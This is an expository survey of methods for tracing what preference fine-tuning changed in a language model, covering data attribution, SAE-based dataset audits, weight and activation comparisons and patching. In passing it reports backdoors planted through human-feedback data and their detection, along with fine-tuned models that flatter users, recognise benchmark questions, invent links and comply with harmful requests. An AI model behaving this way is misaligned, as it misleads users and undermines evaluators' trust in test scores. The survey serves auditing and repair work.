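# Tracing what preference fine-tuning changed in a language model to preference pairs and internal components

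## Preference pairs, internal components and the question that joins them

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of training in which a language model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. A person or another model has judged one response in each pair to be better. Developers use this stage to make models more helpful, better at following instructions and more careful with harmful requests, but it often causes unintended changes too. Tracing such a change means finding out which pairs caused it and what they altered inside the network. This work draws on two fields that developed largely separately. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, and mechanistic interpretability studies the internal parts that produce that behaviour.

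Preference data consists of preference pairs, each a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes several pairs from the dataset behind OLMo 2, a family of open models. One prompt asks for a sarcastic, raging critique of a children's television show. The chosen response declines, saying that such a tone is not productive, and the rejected response writes the critique. Another prompt asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. Here the chosen response writes the poem and the rejected response declines. Either label might be defensible alone, but together they push a model in opposite directions on refusal, and the chosen response complies only with the request aimed at a person. The dataset holds about 378,000 pairs, so a reader who samples a few hundred could easily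 miss the conflict.

### How pairs train a model

Developers use preference pairs to train a model in one of two ways. Both normally start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. The model saved at the end of this stage is called the SFT checkpoint.

The older method uses a reward model, a second network that scores responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors compared outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict which output the contractors would prefer. The team then used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to adjust the language model so that its new responses to another 31,000 prompts, which had no human labels, scored higher. The reward model is usually a copy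 of the SFT checkpoint with one extra layer that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Its training assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the second network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the same goal as the older route: high reward, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The best possible model for that goal has a known form. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by a normalising constant $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives

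$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $\pi^*$ is that best model. Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model yields the DPO loss:

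$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\Delta(x,y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(x,y_l)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the preference dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it; $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is its probability of the whole response $y$ given $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays frozen and is normally the SFT checkpoint. The difference $\Delta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of a response. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps $\pi_\theta$ close to the reference. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any real number into a probability.

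The quantity inside the large round brackets is the implicit reward margin. It is the change in the chosen response's log-probability relative to the starting model, minus the same change for the rejected response, multiplied by $\beta$. The margin is zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical, so the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training raises the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected one's by 3. The margin becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to about 0.47. The same figures result if the chosen response's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one's falls by 6. In that case the model has become less likely to produce either response, and the margin does not show which other responses have become more likely.

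Tracing a change in the language model back to preference pairs is more direct under DPO, where each pair updates the model's own parameters. In the older route, the pairs train a reward model, whose scores on newly generated responses are then used to train the language model, so a full trace has to cover both steps.

When preference training is the suspected cause of a change, the SFT checkpoint should serve as the "before" model. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 pairs from a general-purpose dataset, using both PPO and DPO, and tested them before and after each stage. Agreement with stereotyped statements rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most of the rise came in the supervised stage, which trained the models to imitate the chosen responses and did not use the rejected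 ones. Leakage of private information also grew, mostly during PPO or DPO. Comparing only the first model with the last would have attributed both increases to the preference comparisons.

### What data attribution asks

Training data attribution estimates how a model would differ if a given example had been left out of training. The direct method is to delete one preference pair, retrain and compare the two models, but doing this for every pair in the OLMo 2 dataset would take 378,000 training runs. An influence function avoids retraining by using gradients and curvature to estimate how a measured quantity would change if one example had slightly more or less weight. The curvature comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and for a large model the method has to invert that matrix approximately. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*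 (2023) reports influence estimates for pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters, none of which had preference training.

A simpler form of attribution searches the training data for text that matches the model's output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find it well suited to memorised facts in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety. It suits preference data poorly, because a rejected response may match the output word for word even though its pair trained the model to favour the other response.

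### What component-level interpretability asks

Component-level interpretability is the study of which parts of a model produce a behaviour. A component is any part that researchers can measure separately, from a whole layer down to a single neuron. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose design makes components easier to study. For every token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which runs through all the layers. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back. As Barez and colleagues explain, the stream at any depth is therefore approximately a sum of earlier contributions, which researchers can study one at a time.

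Attention heads and MLP neurons add information to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions by comparing the current token with earlier ones and copying over a weighted, transformed mixture of their information. An MLP neuron works on one position at a time. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a pair of weight vectors, where one determines which pattern in the stream activates the neuron and the other determines what the neuron then adds.

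Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for units that do not correspond to single neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, trained on the activations of a frozen model, that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a very large dictionary. Each entry is called an SAE feature. Many features have a meaning that a person can name, though some turn out to have no causal role in the model. A concept direction, which some authors call a probe, is a vector in a layer's activations that represents a trait such as refusal or flattery. Researchers often compute a refusal direction by taking the average activation on prompts that the model refuses and subtracting the average on matched prompts that it answers. Projecting a new activation onto the vector measures how strongly the trait is present, and adding the vector during generation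 tests whether it affects behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that passing this test does not show that the model represents refusal only in that direction.

The same subtraction works on a preference pair. An activation difference is the model's mean activation on one response minus its mean activation on another response to the same prompt. The activation difference between the chosen and rejected responses represents how the two differ in the model's activation space.

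### The pair-by-component table

Neither kind of answer is enough on its own for a repair. Suppose an attribution method ranks the mocking-poem pair first for some new harmful behaviour. The ranking doesn't show what the model learned from the pair. Training may have weakened a refusal direction, which would affect many kinds of request, or strengthened a feature for satirical verse, which would affect few. If a comparison of the two checkpoints instead shows a weaker refusal direction, it still doesn't show which pairs weakened it. Thousands of pairs reward compliance, many of them properly, and others, like the television critique, reward refusal. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) make the same criticism of work on pretraining in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, arguing that interpretability can recover what a circuit computes without tracing its origin in the data, while ordinary attribution covers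 only the behaviour of the model as a whole.

A table with one row for each preference pair and one column for each component would close the gap. The entry for pair $j$ and component $k$ estimates how much some measured property of component $k$ would change if pair $j$ counted slightly more in training. Each row gives the internal effects of one pair, and each column gives the pairs responsible for one internal change. One would expect the mocking poem to have a negative entry under the refusal direction and the television critique to have a positive one. An entry with the wrong sign would be a reason to re-examine the pair or the direction.

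The table fits a pattern that *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) finds across three literatures. In each, researchers look for a function $g$ that assigns scores for a given model output $f(x)$. Input attribution scores parts of the input, data attribution scores training examples, and component attribution scores model components. The three also use similar techniques.

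| What receives a score | Change it and compare | Take a gradient | Fit a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the input | Mask a word and rerun the model | Sensitivity of the output to the input | Predict the output from the parts present |
| Training example | Leave the example out and retrain | Influence function | Predict the output from the examples in the training set |
| Component | Replace its activation and rerun the model | Sensitivity of the output to the activation | Predict the output from the components left intact |

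To fill in the pair-by-component table, data attribution must target a component's activation or effect instead of the final output. Data and component attribution are similar in form, but changing a training example requires another training run, which takes far more compute than rerunning a finished model with a component changed. Most of the approximation in a joint trace is therefore on the data side. The table is also large, since 378,000 pairs and 1,000 attention heads alone give 378 million entries. Nor can the entries simply be added together. Zhang and colleagues note that leave-one-out scores overlook interactions between examples. If two pairs teach the same thing, removing either may change little while removing both changes a great deal.

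Such a table is most immediately useful to a team that has just trained a model and dislikes part of the result. For example, after DPO on the OLMo 2 pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model began to comply with certain harmful requests that its SFT checkpoint had refused. Discarding all the data would be wasteful, because DPO can also improve a model. In separate work on Dolci, a newer preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs, Goodfire found that DPO improved general performance but made models less robust to some harmful requests. The team therefore has to find the pairs to delete or relabel and keep the rest. Reading all 378,000 OLMo 2 pairs at one minute each would take 6,300 hours, roughly three years of one person's working time, and the reader would still be guessing which of the odd-looking pairs had mattered. An auditor who suspects that somebody has planted pairs in a dataset has a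 harder search, because the auditor may not know what behaviour to look for.

An investigator first inspects the preference pairs for what they could teach, then compares the SFT checkpoint with the preference-trained model to locate the components that changed. Next, the investigator scores the pairs and links the scores to those components. Finally, the investigator removes, relabels or repeats the flagged pairs, trains again and measures whether the predicted change follows.

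## Inspecting a preference dataset through model features before training

An auditor can inspect the data before preference training, using only the preference pairs and the SFT checkpoint. If chosen responses regularly contain more of some property than rejected ones, training will probably increase that property in the model. Developers have long made this check for simple properties such as length. SAE features extend it to properties nobody listed in advance. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), working mainly at Goodfire, built such an inspection in *Anatomy of Post-Training* and then trained models to see how well it had predicted the result.

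Their reasoning starts from the same formula for the best possible model as DPO. Suppose that the reward $r$ in it is really a sum of scores for separate concepts, such as politeness, refusal or the use of tables. Then

$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x),$$

where $c_i(x,y)$ is a classifier's score for how far response $y$ expresses concept $i$, and $K(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Any concept that goes along with the labels adds a term to the sum, whether or not the developers meant to reward it. The auditor's task is to find those terms. The formula treats the concepts as independent of one another, which is often untrue in practice and limits how well the repairs work.

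### From activations to feature clusters

The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on the supervised part of Dolci to get an SFT checkpoint. They then trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the activations of one of its later layers (layer 24 of 32 according to the main text, layer 20 according to the appendix). Next they ran the checkpoint on every prompt, chosen response and rejected response in the preference data and recorded which features were active on each token.

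Responses differ in length, so the team reduced each one to a single number per feature. One option is the feature's highest activation in the response, which captures a concept that appears strongly but briefly. The other is its firing frequency, the share of tokens on which it is active, which reflects how much of the response the concept takes up.

Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour. For example, an SAE may have separate features for bold text in Markdown and in LaTeX. The team therefore grouped features that tend to be active together, producing 814 clusters in one version of the analysis. A language model wrote a short description of what each cluster seemed to represent. These descriptions help people browse the results but are not used in the statistics.

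### Comparing one group of pairs with the rest

Counting features across the whole dataset can mislead. Refusal features might be more common in chosen responses because annotators rightly preferred refusals of dangerous requests, or because they preferred refusals of harmless ones. The inspection therefore divides the pairs into groups and compares each group with the rest of the data:

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \in G_k} u_{i,m} \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \notin G_k} u_{i,m}$$

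Here $G_k$ is a group of pairs, $m$ is a cluster of features, and $u_{i,m}$ measures how much more the chosen response in pair $i$ expresses that cluster than the rejected response does. A positive $\Delta_{k,m}$ means that the labels favour the cluster more in this group than elsewhere. Subtracting the second mean removes effects common to the whole dataset. For example, if chosen responses are usually longer, almost every feature has more chances to appear in them, whichever group they belong to.

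Bhalla and colleagues calculate this statistic in two ways. The *prompt-conditioned view* groups pairs by what their prompts contain. It clusters features that are active on the same prompts, scores every prompt on each cluster, and takes the highest-scoring pairs as the group. On the response side it clusters features whose chosen-minus-rejected differences rise and fall together, and calculates

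$$u_{i,m} = \operatorname*{mean}_{g\in R_m}\frac{D_{i,g}-\mu_g}{\sigma_g},$$

where $R_m$ is the set of features in cluster $m$ and $D_{i,g}$ is feature $g$'s value on the chosen response minus its value on the rejected one. The mean $\mu_g$ and standard deviation $\sigma_g$ of that difference come from the whole dataset. The output is a list of hypotheses of the form "on prompts about speculative physics, chosen responses contain more flattery".

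The *feature-conditioned view* starts from a concept in the responses and looks for the parts of the dataset where the labels favour or penalise it. It groups pairs by the topics that appear in either response, using

$$s_{i,m} = \sum_{g\in R_m}\left(c_{i,g} + r_{i,g}\right),$$

where $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ are the firing frequencies of feature $g$ on the chosen and rejected responses. Adding the two ignores which response won. Had the team grouped pairs by the difference instead, finding a difference inside each group would have been guaranteed. With the sum, two pairs about graphic violence can fall into the same group even if the chosen response refuses in one and the rejected response refuses in the other. The team set aside 12,993 pairs with very little feature activity and sorted the other 246,849 into 512 groups, with a median size of 401.

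The labels enter only after the groups are fixed:

$$u_{i,m} = \operatorname*{mean}_{g\in R_m}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{c_{i,g}>0.01\}-\mathbf{1}\{r_{i,g}>0.01\}\Big)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A feature contributes $+1$ if it is active on more than 1% of tokens in only the chosen response, $-1$ if in only the rejected response, and 0 otherwise. If four of a cluster's ten refusal features pass this threshold in the rejected response and none do in the chosen one, the pair scores $-0.4$. If pairs about weapons average $-0.15$ and all other pairs average $0.02$, then $\Delta$ is $-0.17$, and the labels on weapons prompts penalise refusal.

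For each combination, the team also reports an effect size $d$, which is $\Delta$ divided by the standard deviation of $u$, and a statistic $z$, which is $\Delta$ divided by the standard error. In its public viewer for the Dolci results, Goodfire advises users to rank by $z$ but not to read it as a formal significance test, because the data violate the test's assumption of independence and the values are too high.

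As a split-half check against flukes, the team recalculates $\Delta$ separately on the even-numbered and odd-numbered rows of the dataset and keeps a combination of group and cluster only if $\Delta$ has the same sign in both halves. This filter is weak by itself because a combination with no real effect would pass about half the time, and 512 groups and 814 clusters make roughly 417,000 combinations. The ranking does more to guard against flukes. By default it orders results by the smaller of the effects in the two halves, and it leaves out clusters with fewer than 10 features and groups with fewer than 25 pairs.

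### Predictions and outcomes on Dolci

To test the predictions, the team trained the SFT checkpoint with DPO for one pass through Dolci's 259,922 preference pairs. They sampled responses to Dolci prompts from the model before and after training, measured the features of both sets with the SAE, and compared the observed changes with the predicted ones. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes in the feature-conditioned view ($R^2 = 0.9$) and 58% in the prompt-conditioned view ($R^2 = 0.58$).

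The first figure is high for a method that uses no gradients and no training run. Comparing chosen and rejected text was enough to predict most of what DPO did to the measured features. But the correlation comes from one model and one dataset, which also supplied the test prompts, so it is unclear how well the predictions hold for unfamiliar requests.

The effects of training are harder to predict for rare types of prompt, because pairs on other subjects can easily outweigh the few pairs that cover them. The prompt clusters the team flagged often covered about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs. The estimate of $\Delta$ is also noisier for a small group. By contrast, bold text, stock refusal phrases and a chatty tone occur all over the dataset, and thousands of pairs push the model consistently toward or away from each of them.

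The feature-conditioned view showed that one harmful lesson in the dataset was to comply with unsafe requests, which the labels favoured in some groups of pairs. After DPO, models of 7 to 70 billion parameters refused less often than before on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and on similar tests, though the largest model had trained on a different preference mixture. In one example, the SFT checkpoint refused and redirected the user, while the DPO model did most of what the user asked and added disclaimers. The models also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO. Training had made them more compliant in general, which is an improvement for harmless requests but not for harmful ones.

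The prompt-conditioned view turned up four narrower problems, and all four grew after DPO:

- agreeing with and praising users who put forward speculative physics;
- writing fan fiction on questionable themes;
- recognising which benchmark a question came from, which makes later test scores less trustworthy;
- adding web links to answers on sensitive subjects, where nearly all the links turned out to be invented.

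A developer probably would not have thought to test for flattery about physics in particular. The main advantage of searching without a fixed list is that it can find behaviors like this.

### Four repairs

Once an auditor finds an unwanted concept, the developer can try to stop the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues compare four ways to do this.

| Repair | What the developer does during training |
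|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes pairs, or individual tokens, in which the concept accounts for the preference |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, and drops it once training is over |
| Activation steering | Adds the trait's concept direction to the model's activations, and stops once training is over |
| Reward shaping | Subtracts a multiple of the concept's score from the reward |

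Inoculation prompting and steering both work by making the unwanted trait more likely during training. If the prompt already asks for flattery, a flattering chosen response is likely without any change to the model's parameters, so training pushes the model less toward flattery in general.

The same logic is easiest to see in the loss. If $M$ is the implicit reward margin of a pair, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the concept's scores on the chosen and rejected responses, the corrected DPO loss is

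$$-\log\sigma\big(M + \lambda\,(s_w - s_l)\big),$$

with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the correction. If the chosen response shows much more of the unwanted trait, so that the added term equals 1, the loss starts at 0.31 instead of 0.69. The pair's pull on the parameters falls by nearly half, from 0.5 to 0.27 on the scale of the logistic function. Reversing the sign of $\lambda$ strengthens a trait instead.

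The team first tested the repairs on five traits it had planted: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict, and a habit of working goblins into explanations. They rewrote about 5% of the responses in the supervised data and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs (13,680) so that the chosen response showed a trait and the rejected one was neutral. This was enough to produce every trait. Half of the goblin model's sampled answers to a suite of reasoning and knowledge tests mentioned goblins. All four repairs reduced the traits, although filtering individual tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits such as formality than for the goblin habit, which depends on particular words.

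The trial provides better evidence about repair than about discovery, because the team knew each trait in advance and built its concept direction from separate examples. It also does not isolate the effect of the preference pairs, because the team altered the supervised data too. They did this because it is hard to use DPO to amplify behavior that the SFT checkpoint almost never shows, unless the developer uses harsher settings that damage the model's other abilities.

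Results on unaltered Dolci were more mixed. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best for excessive formatting, bringing bold text, emoji, tables and similar formatting back towards the SFT level with little loss of general ability. But correcting one of these usually reduced the others too, because many of the detectors responded to elaborate style in general. SAE features were more selective than the alternatives but removed less of the target behaviour.

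For refusal of harmful requests, reward shaping was the most consistent method across the models, and raising $\lambda$ could push refusal higher than the data alone would support. Inoculation prompting gave no reliable benefit. Steering failed when the team added the refusal direction while the model processed chosen responses. The trained model became less sensitive to that direction, so adding it later produced fewer refusals. Steering on the rejected responses, which sometimes contain proper refusals, worked better.

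The four narrow problems were the hardest to fix. The best repair for each reduced the problem on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. The physics case suggests one reason, which is that the SFT checkpoint was already sycophantic on general tests, and the preference data outside the physics cluster contained little about sycophancy that a repair could change.

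### Features of the difference between two responses

Bhalla and colleagues' method requires the model's activations and an SAE trained on them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, present a method that requires only the text and the labels. They use text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to represent what a passage means. For each pair, they subtract the embedding of response B from that of response A, then train a small SAE on the differences. The SAE has 32 features, about four of which are active on a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when A shows more of the concept and negative when B does.

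A language model describes each feature after reading five pairs with large values for it. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the team discards the feature if that model's judgements do not correlate with the feature's actual values. The remaining features show which preferences the dataset can measure. For example, if no two responses in a pair differ in political tone, the labels cannot show a preference about political tone. This step needs no labels, so a developer could check how varied the responses are before paying annotators.

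To find out what annotators preferred, the team fits a logistic regression for each feature:

$$\Pr(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell\right)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The regression estimates $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ from the data, and $\beta_j$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. The regression includes $\ell$ because annotators often favour longer answers, and without it any feature typical of long answers would appear to be preferred.

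The team applied the method to seven datasets and found conflicting preferences among them. In LMArena, where visitors to a public website vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered the predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic built to train helpful and harmless assistants, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the predicted win rate by 14 points. Developers often mix preference datasets, and a developer who mixes these two trains the model on contradictory signals about refusal.

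A strong effect can also have an ordinary cause. In a dataset called Community Alignment, responses lost 34 points for mentioning environmental sustainability. The examples suggest that annotators rejected these responses because the mentions were irrelevant. One user wanted outfit ideas for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand to help the environment. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. A model trained on such pairs might still learn to avoid sustainability where it is relevant, so an auditor has to read the pairs that produced an effect before deciding how to address it.

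Movva and colleagues also tested a repair. In the LMArena pairs with the highest values on the refusal feature, one response usually declined a toxic request, the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the second. The team swapped the labels on the top 1,000 such pairs and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The swap raised accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. Other scores stayed within the margin of error. The original labels on this small set of pairs had evidently lowered safety accuracy a great deal. However, the repaired model still got most of the safety questions wrong, and the team did not train a language model with it. SAFER, a related method, looks for such pairs using features from inside a reward model.

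### Correlation and coverage

The values $u_{i,m}$ already resemble the pair-by-component table, with feature clusters as its columns, but they describe how two responses differ, and an auditor looking for causes needs to know how training on the pair changed the model. A pair with a striking difference may have contributed little, because under DPO a pair has little further effect once the model strongly favours the chosen response. A pair with no refusal in it may also shift the model's refusals, because all behaviours share the same parameters. A high $R^2$ shows that the dataset as a whole pushed a feature the predicted way, but not how much each pair contributed. Movva and colleagues add that their features correlate with annotators' choices and may not have caused them, though a model can learn a feature either way.

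The fan fiction on questionable themes is an example of this problem. Bhalla and colleagues searched for characteristic text patterns to find and remove the preference pairs that showed the behaviour, but DPO still increased it. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the supervised data. They think the SFT checkpoint had already learned to write such stories, and that other preference pairs, perhaps including ordinary fan fiction, then amplified this tendency. When a behaviour has already appeared, comparing its activation difference with that of each pair gives an auditor a more specific list of pairs that may have caused it.

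Both methods also miss whatever their features cannot represent. The SAE for the Llama model reproduces 83% of the variance in activations on the Dolci pairs, and no ranking can include the rest. Movva and colleagues leave out mathematics and coding questions, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct, so their inspection would not catch a dataset that rewarded subtly wrong proofs. Their features also predict labels much better on some datasets than on others. In the first version of the paper, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) report that the features recovered 93% of a reward model's advantage over chance on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

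A larger dictionary helps somewhat. On Community Alignment, going from 32 features to 128 raised the number of distinct, well-described features from 24 to 72, but also produced more duplicates. A larger dictionary might not reveal a rare trigger phrase that someone had planted in a couple of dozen pairs. The phrase might have no feature of its own, and the grouping could scatter those pairs among hundreds of unrelated pairs on the same topics.

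## Finding which components the fine-tune changed

The SFT checkpoint and the preference-trained model share an architecture, so every weight, neuron and attention head in one has a counterpart in the other. An investigator can compare the two to look for differences, then test which differences produce the new behaviour. The aim is to identify a specific component, such as one direction in one layer, to use as a column in the pair-by-component table.

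### Fixing the behaviour

The investigator first chooses a behaviour, a way to score it and a fixed set of prompts, then runs every saved checkpoint on those prompts. The scores show which stage of training changed the behaviour. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark that tests for advice that puts warmth ahead of what the user needs, makes this comparison for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The rate of one type of failure stayed at 52.3% through supervised fine-tuning and fell to 13.8% after DPO, while another type fell mostly during supervised fine-tuning.

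Both models should also read the same text. Left to themselves, they write different responses, and activations depend on the words as well as on the model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, let the SFT checkpoint write the responses and then ran both models over them. They gave each neuron $i$ a change score:

$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(a_i^{\text{SFT}}(t)-a_i^{\text{DPO}}(t)\Big)^2}$$

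Here $T$ is the number of response tokens and $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$. A high score means the neuron's activation changed a lot, in either direction.

### Comparing weights

Comparing weights requires no prompts. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues measured how far each MLP layer's weights moved during training on human feedback. They trained SAEs only on the five layers that moved farthest, which were mostly deep ones. This saved a good deal of computing, but it assumed that the largest changes held most of what the model had learned.

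Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, examine the direction of the change as well as its size. If training changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W$, the matrix's output for an activation $a$ changes by $\Delta W a$. Singular value decomposition splits the change into simple terms:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term multiplies the input's component along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i$ and adds that multiple of $u_i$ to the output. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest output directions from each layer's attention block and the 20 strongest from its MLP. They then run ordinary conversations through the model and look at the texts that align most with each direction.

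The method can detect behaviours too rare to have an SAE feature. In one model with a backdoor planted through its human-feedback data, a standard analysis of activations separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts when the sample held 313 of them, but not when it held 10. A single direction from the weights separated them cleanly. Across nine backdoor set-ups, the method flagged at least 93% of triggered completions in eight and 67% in the ninth, where the trigger words were also common in ordinary text. The false-alarm rate stayed below 1%. An investigator still needs some text containing the trigger to discover an unknown backdoor this way.

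Zhong and Raghunathan compared the directions for the original 7-billion-parameter OLMo with its training data, which is public. A language model summarised the most extreme transcripts for each direction, and another classified 3,000 training examples by topic. Political content made up between 1.74% and 3.74% of the data, but no direction's summary mentioned it. Mathematics made up 4.84% of the supervised data and 7.74% of the preference data, but only 15 directions (1.5%) concerned it. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the data, and three directions concerned them.

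Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the presence of data may not be enough to change behaviour, noting that OLMo solved only 8.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. Other explanations are possible, since a keyword search of ten-word summaries can overlook a topic, and one strong direction may matter more than several weak ones. The comparison also doesn't separate supervised training from preference training. Even so, an investigator should not estimate a topic's effect on the model from its share of the dataset.

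Weight comparisons can miss important changes too. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) studies models trained with DPO on one preference after another. Preferences learned earlier changed even when the weight updates from the two stages were nearly perpendicular, so direct conflict between the updates does not easily explain the change. The paper calls this evidence suggestive because it covers only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights.

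### Comparing activations and features

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares six preference-training methods on three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The methods include PPO, DPO, KTO (which uses single responses labelled good or bad) and GRPO (which compares several responses to the same prompt). Each "before" model was the developer's public instruction-tuned release. The team trained with LoRA on the attention layers only.

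They trained a linear classifier at every layer to distinguish chosen-minus-rejected activation differences from rejected-minus-chosen ones. High accuracy means a single direction in that layer separates preferred responses from rejected ones well. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer for four of the methods, with the layer number in brackets.

| Model | Before | PPO | DPO | GRPO | KTO |
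|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 76.6% (19) | 76.6% (18) | 76.7% (18) | 81.8% (19) | 92.2% (22) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.4% (11) | 84.7% (11) | 80.3% (13) | 94.6% (13) | 95.8% (24) |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.0% (24) | 89.0% (22) | 84.7% (20) | 94.8% (20) | 97.0% (25) |

DPO made preferences harder for the classifier to detect in two models and left the third unchanged, so a finding about one model may not apply to another. Lower classifier accuracy does not mean worse behaviour. The Llama model's average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning, rose slightly after DPO, from 6.33 to 6.45. The gains under KTO are hard to interpret because the team sampled the classifier's examples from the version of the dataset that matched each method, so some of the difference may come from the examples.

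The team also trained crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that learn one dictionary of features for two models. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model. If one vector is much longer, the feature belongs mainly to that model, and if the two point in different directions, training has rotated the feature. DPO rotated many shared features, while a method called ORPO mostly weakened them. However, about 95% of the crosscoder features were inactive by the end of training, so these results come from only about 5% of them.

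Sinha and colleagues report a similar problem with ordinary SAEs, which fit the models less well after preference training. On Llama, the share of variance explained was 93% before training and 71% after KTO, but the first figure comes from layer 11 and the second from layer 24. But on Qwen3, the SAEs for several trained models explained more variance than the SAE for the original model. The team did no patching or ablation and describes its results as diagnostic rather than causal.

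### From a large change to a cause

A component can change a lot without affecting the behaviour in question, because later layers may not use what it adds or a change elsewhere may cancel it. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where adding a single trained vector at a lower or middle layer recovered most of the improvement from training. Vectors added near the output moved the average activation further but helped less, so ranking layers by size of change would have put the wrong ones first.

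Activation patching tests for cause. The investigator runs the SFT checkpoint on a prompt, replaces the activation of component $k$ with its value from the DPO model, and lets the later layers continue from there. If $B$ is the score for the behaviour, the share of the change that the patch reproduces is

$$F_k = \frac{B(\text{SFT with } k \text{ from DPO}) - B(\text{SFT})}{B(\text{DPO}) - B(\text{SFT})}.$$

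A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it reproduced the whole change. This patch tests whether the component's change is enough to produce the behaviour. The investigator can also patch in the opposite direction, putting the SFT activation into the DPO model, to test whether the behaviour depends on that change. A component can pass the first test and fail the second if another part of the model can also produce the behaviour.

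Most patching studies measure the effect on a single next token, but refusal and flattery develop over a whole response, so Chen and colleagues patch during generation. For each token, they run the DPO model on the text so far, copy the chosen activations into the SFT checkpoint, and use that checkpoint to generate the token.

In ablation, which needs only one model, the investigator removes a component's contribution and measures the effect. Setting an activation to zero can give later layers an input unlike any they normally receive, and the resulting damage may be unrelated to the behaviour. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that read both text and images, instead replaces each neuron's activation with its average on harmless queries. It uses a probe to narrow about a million neurons to about a thousand, then compares the effect of each with that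 of 300 control neurons. It then repeats the search, in case other neurons take over from the ones already found.

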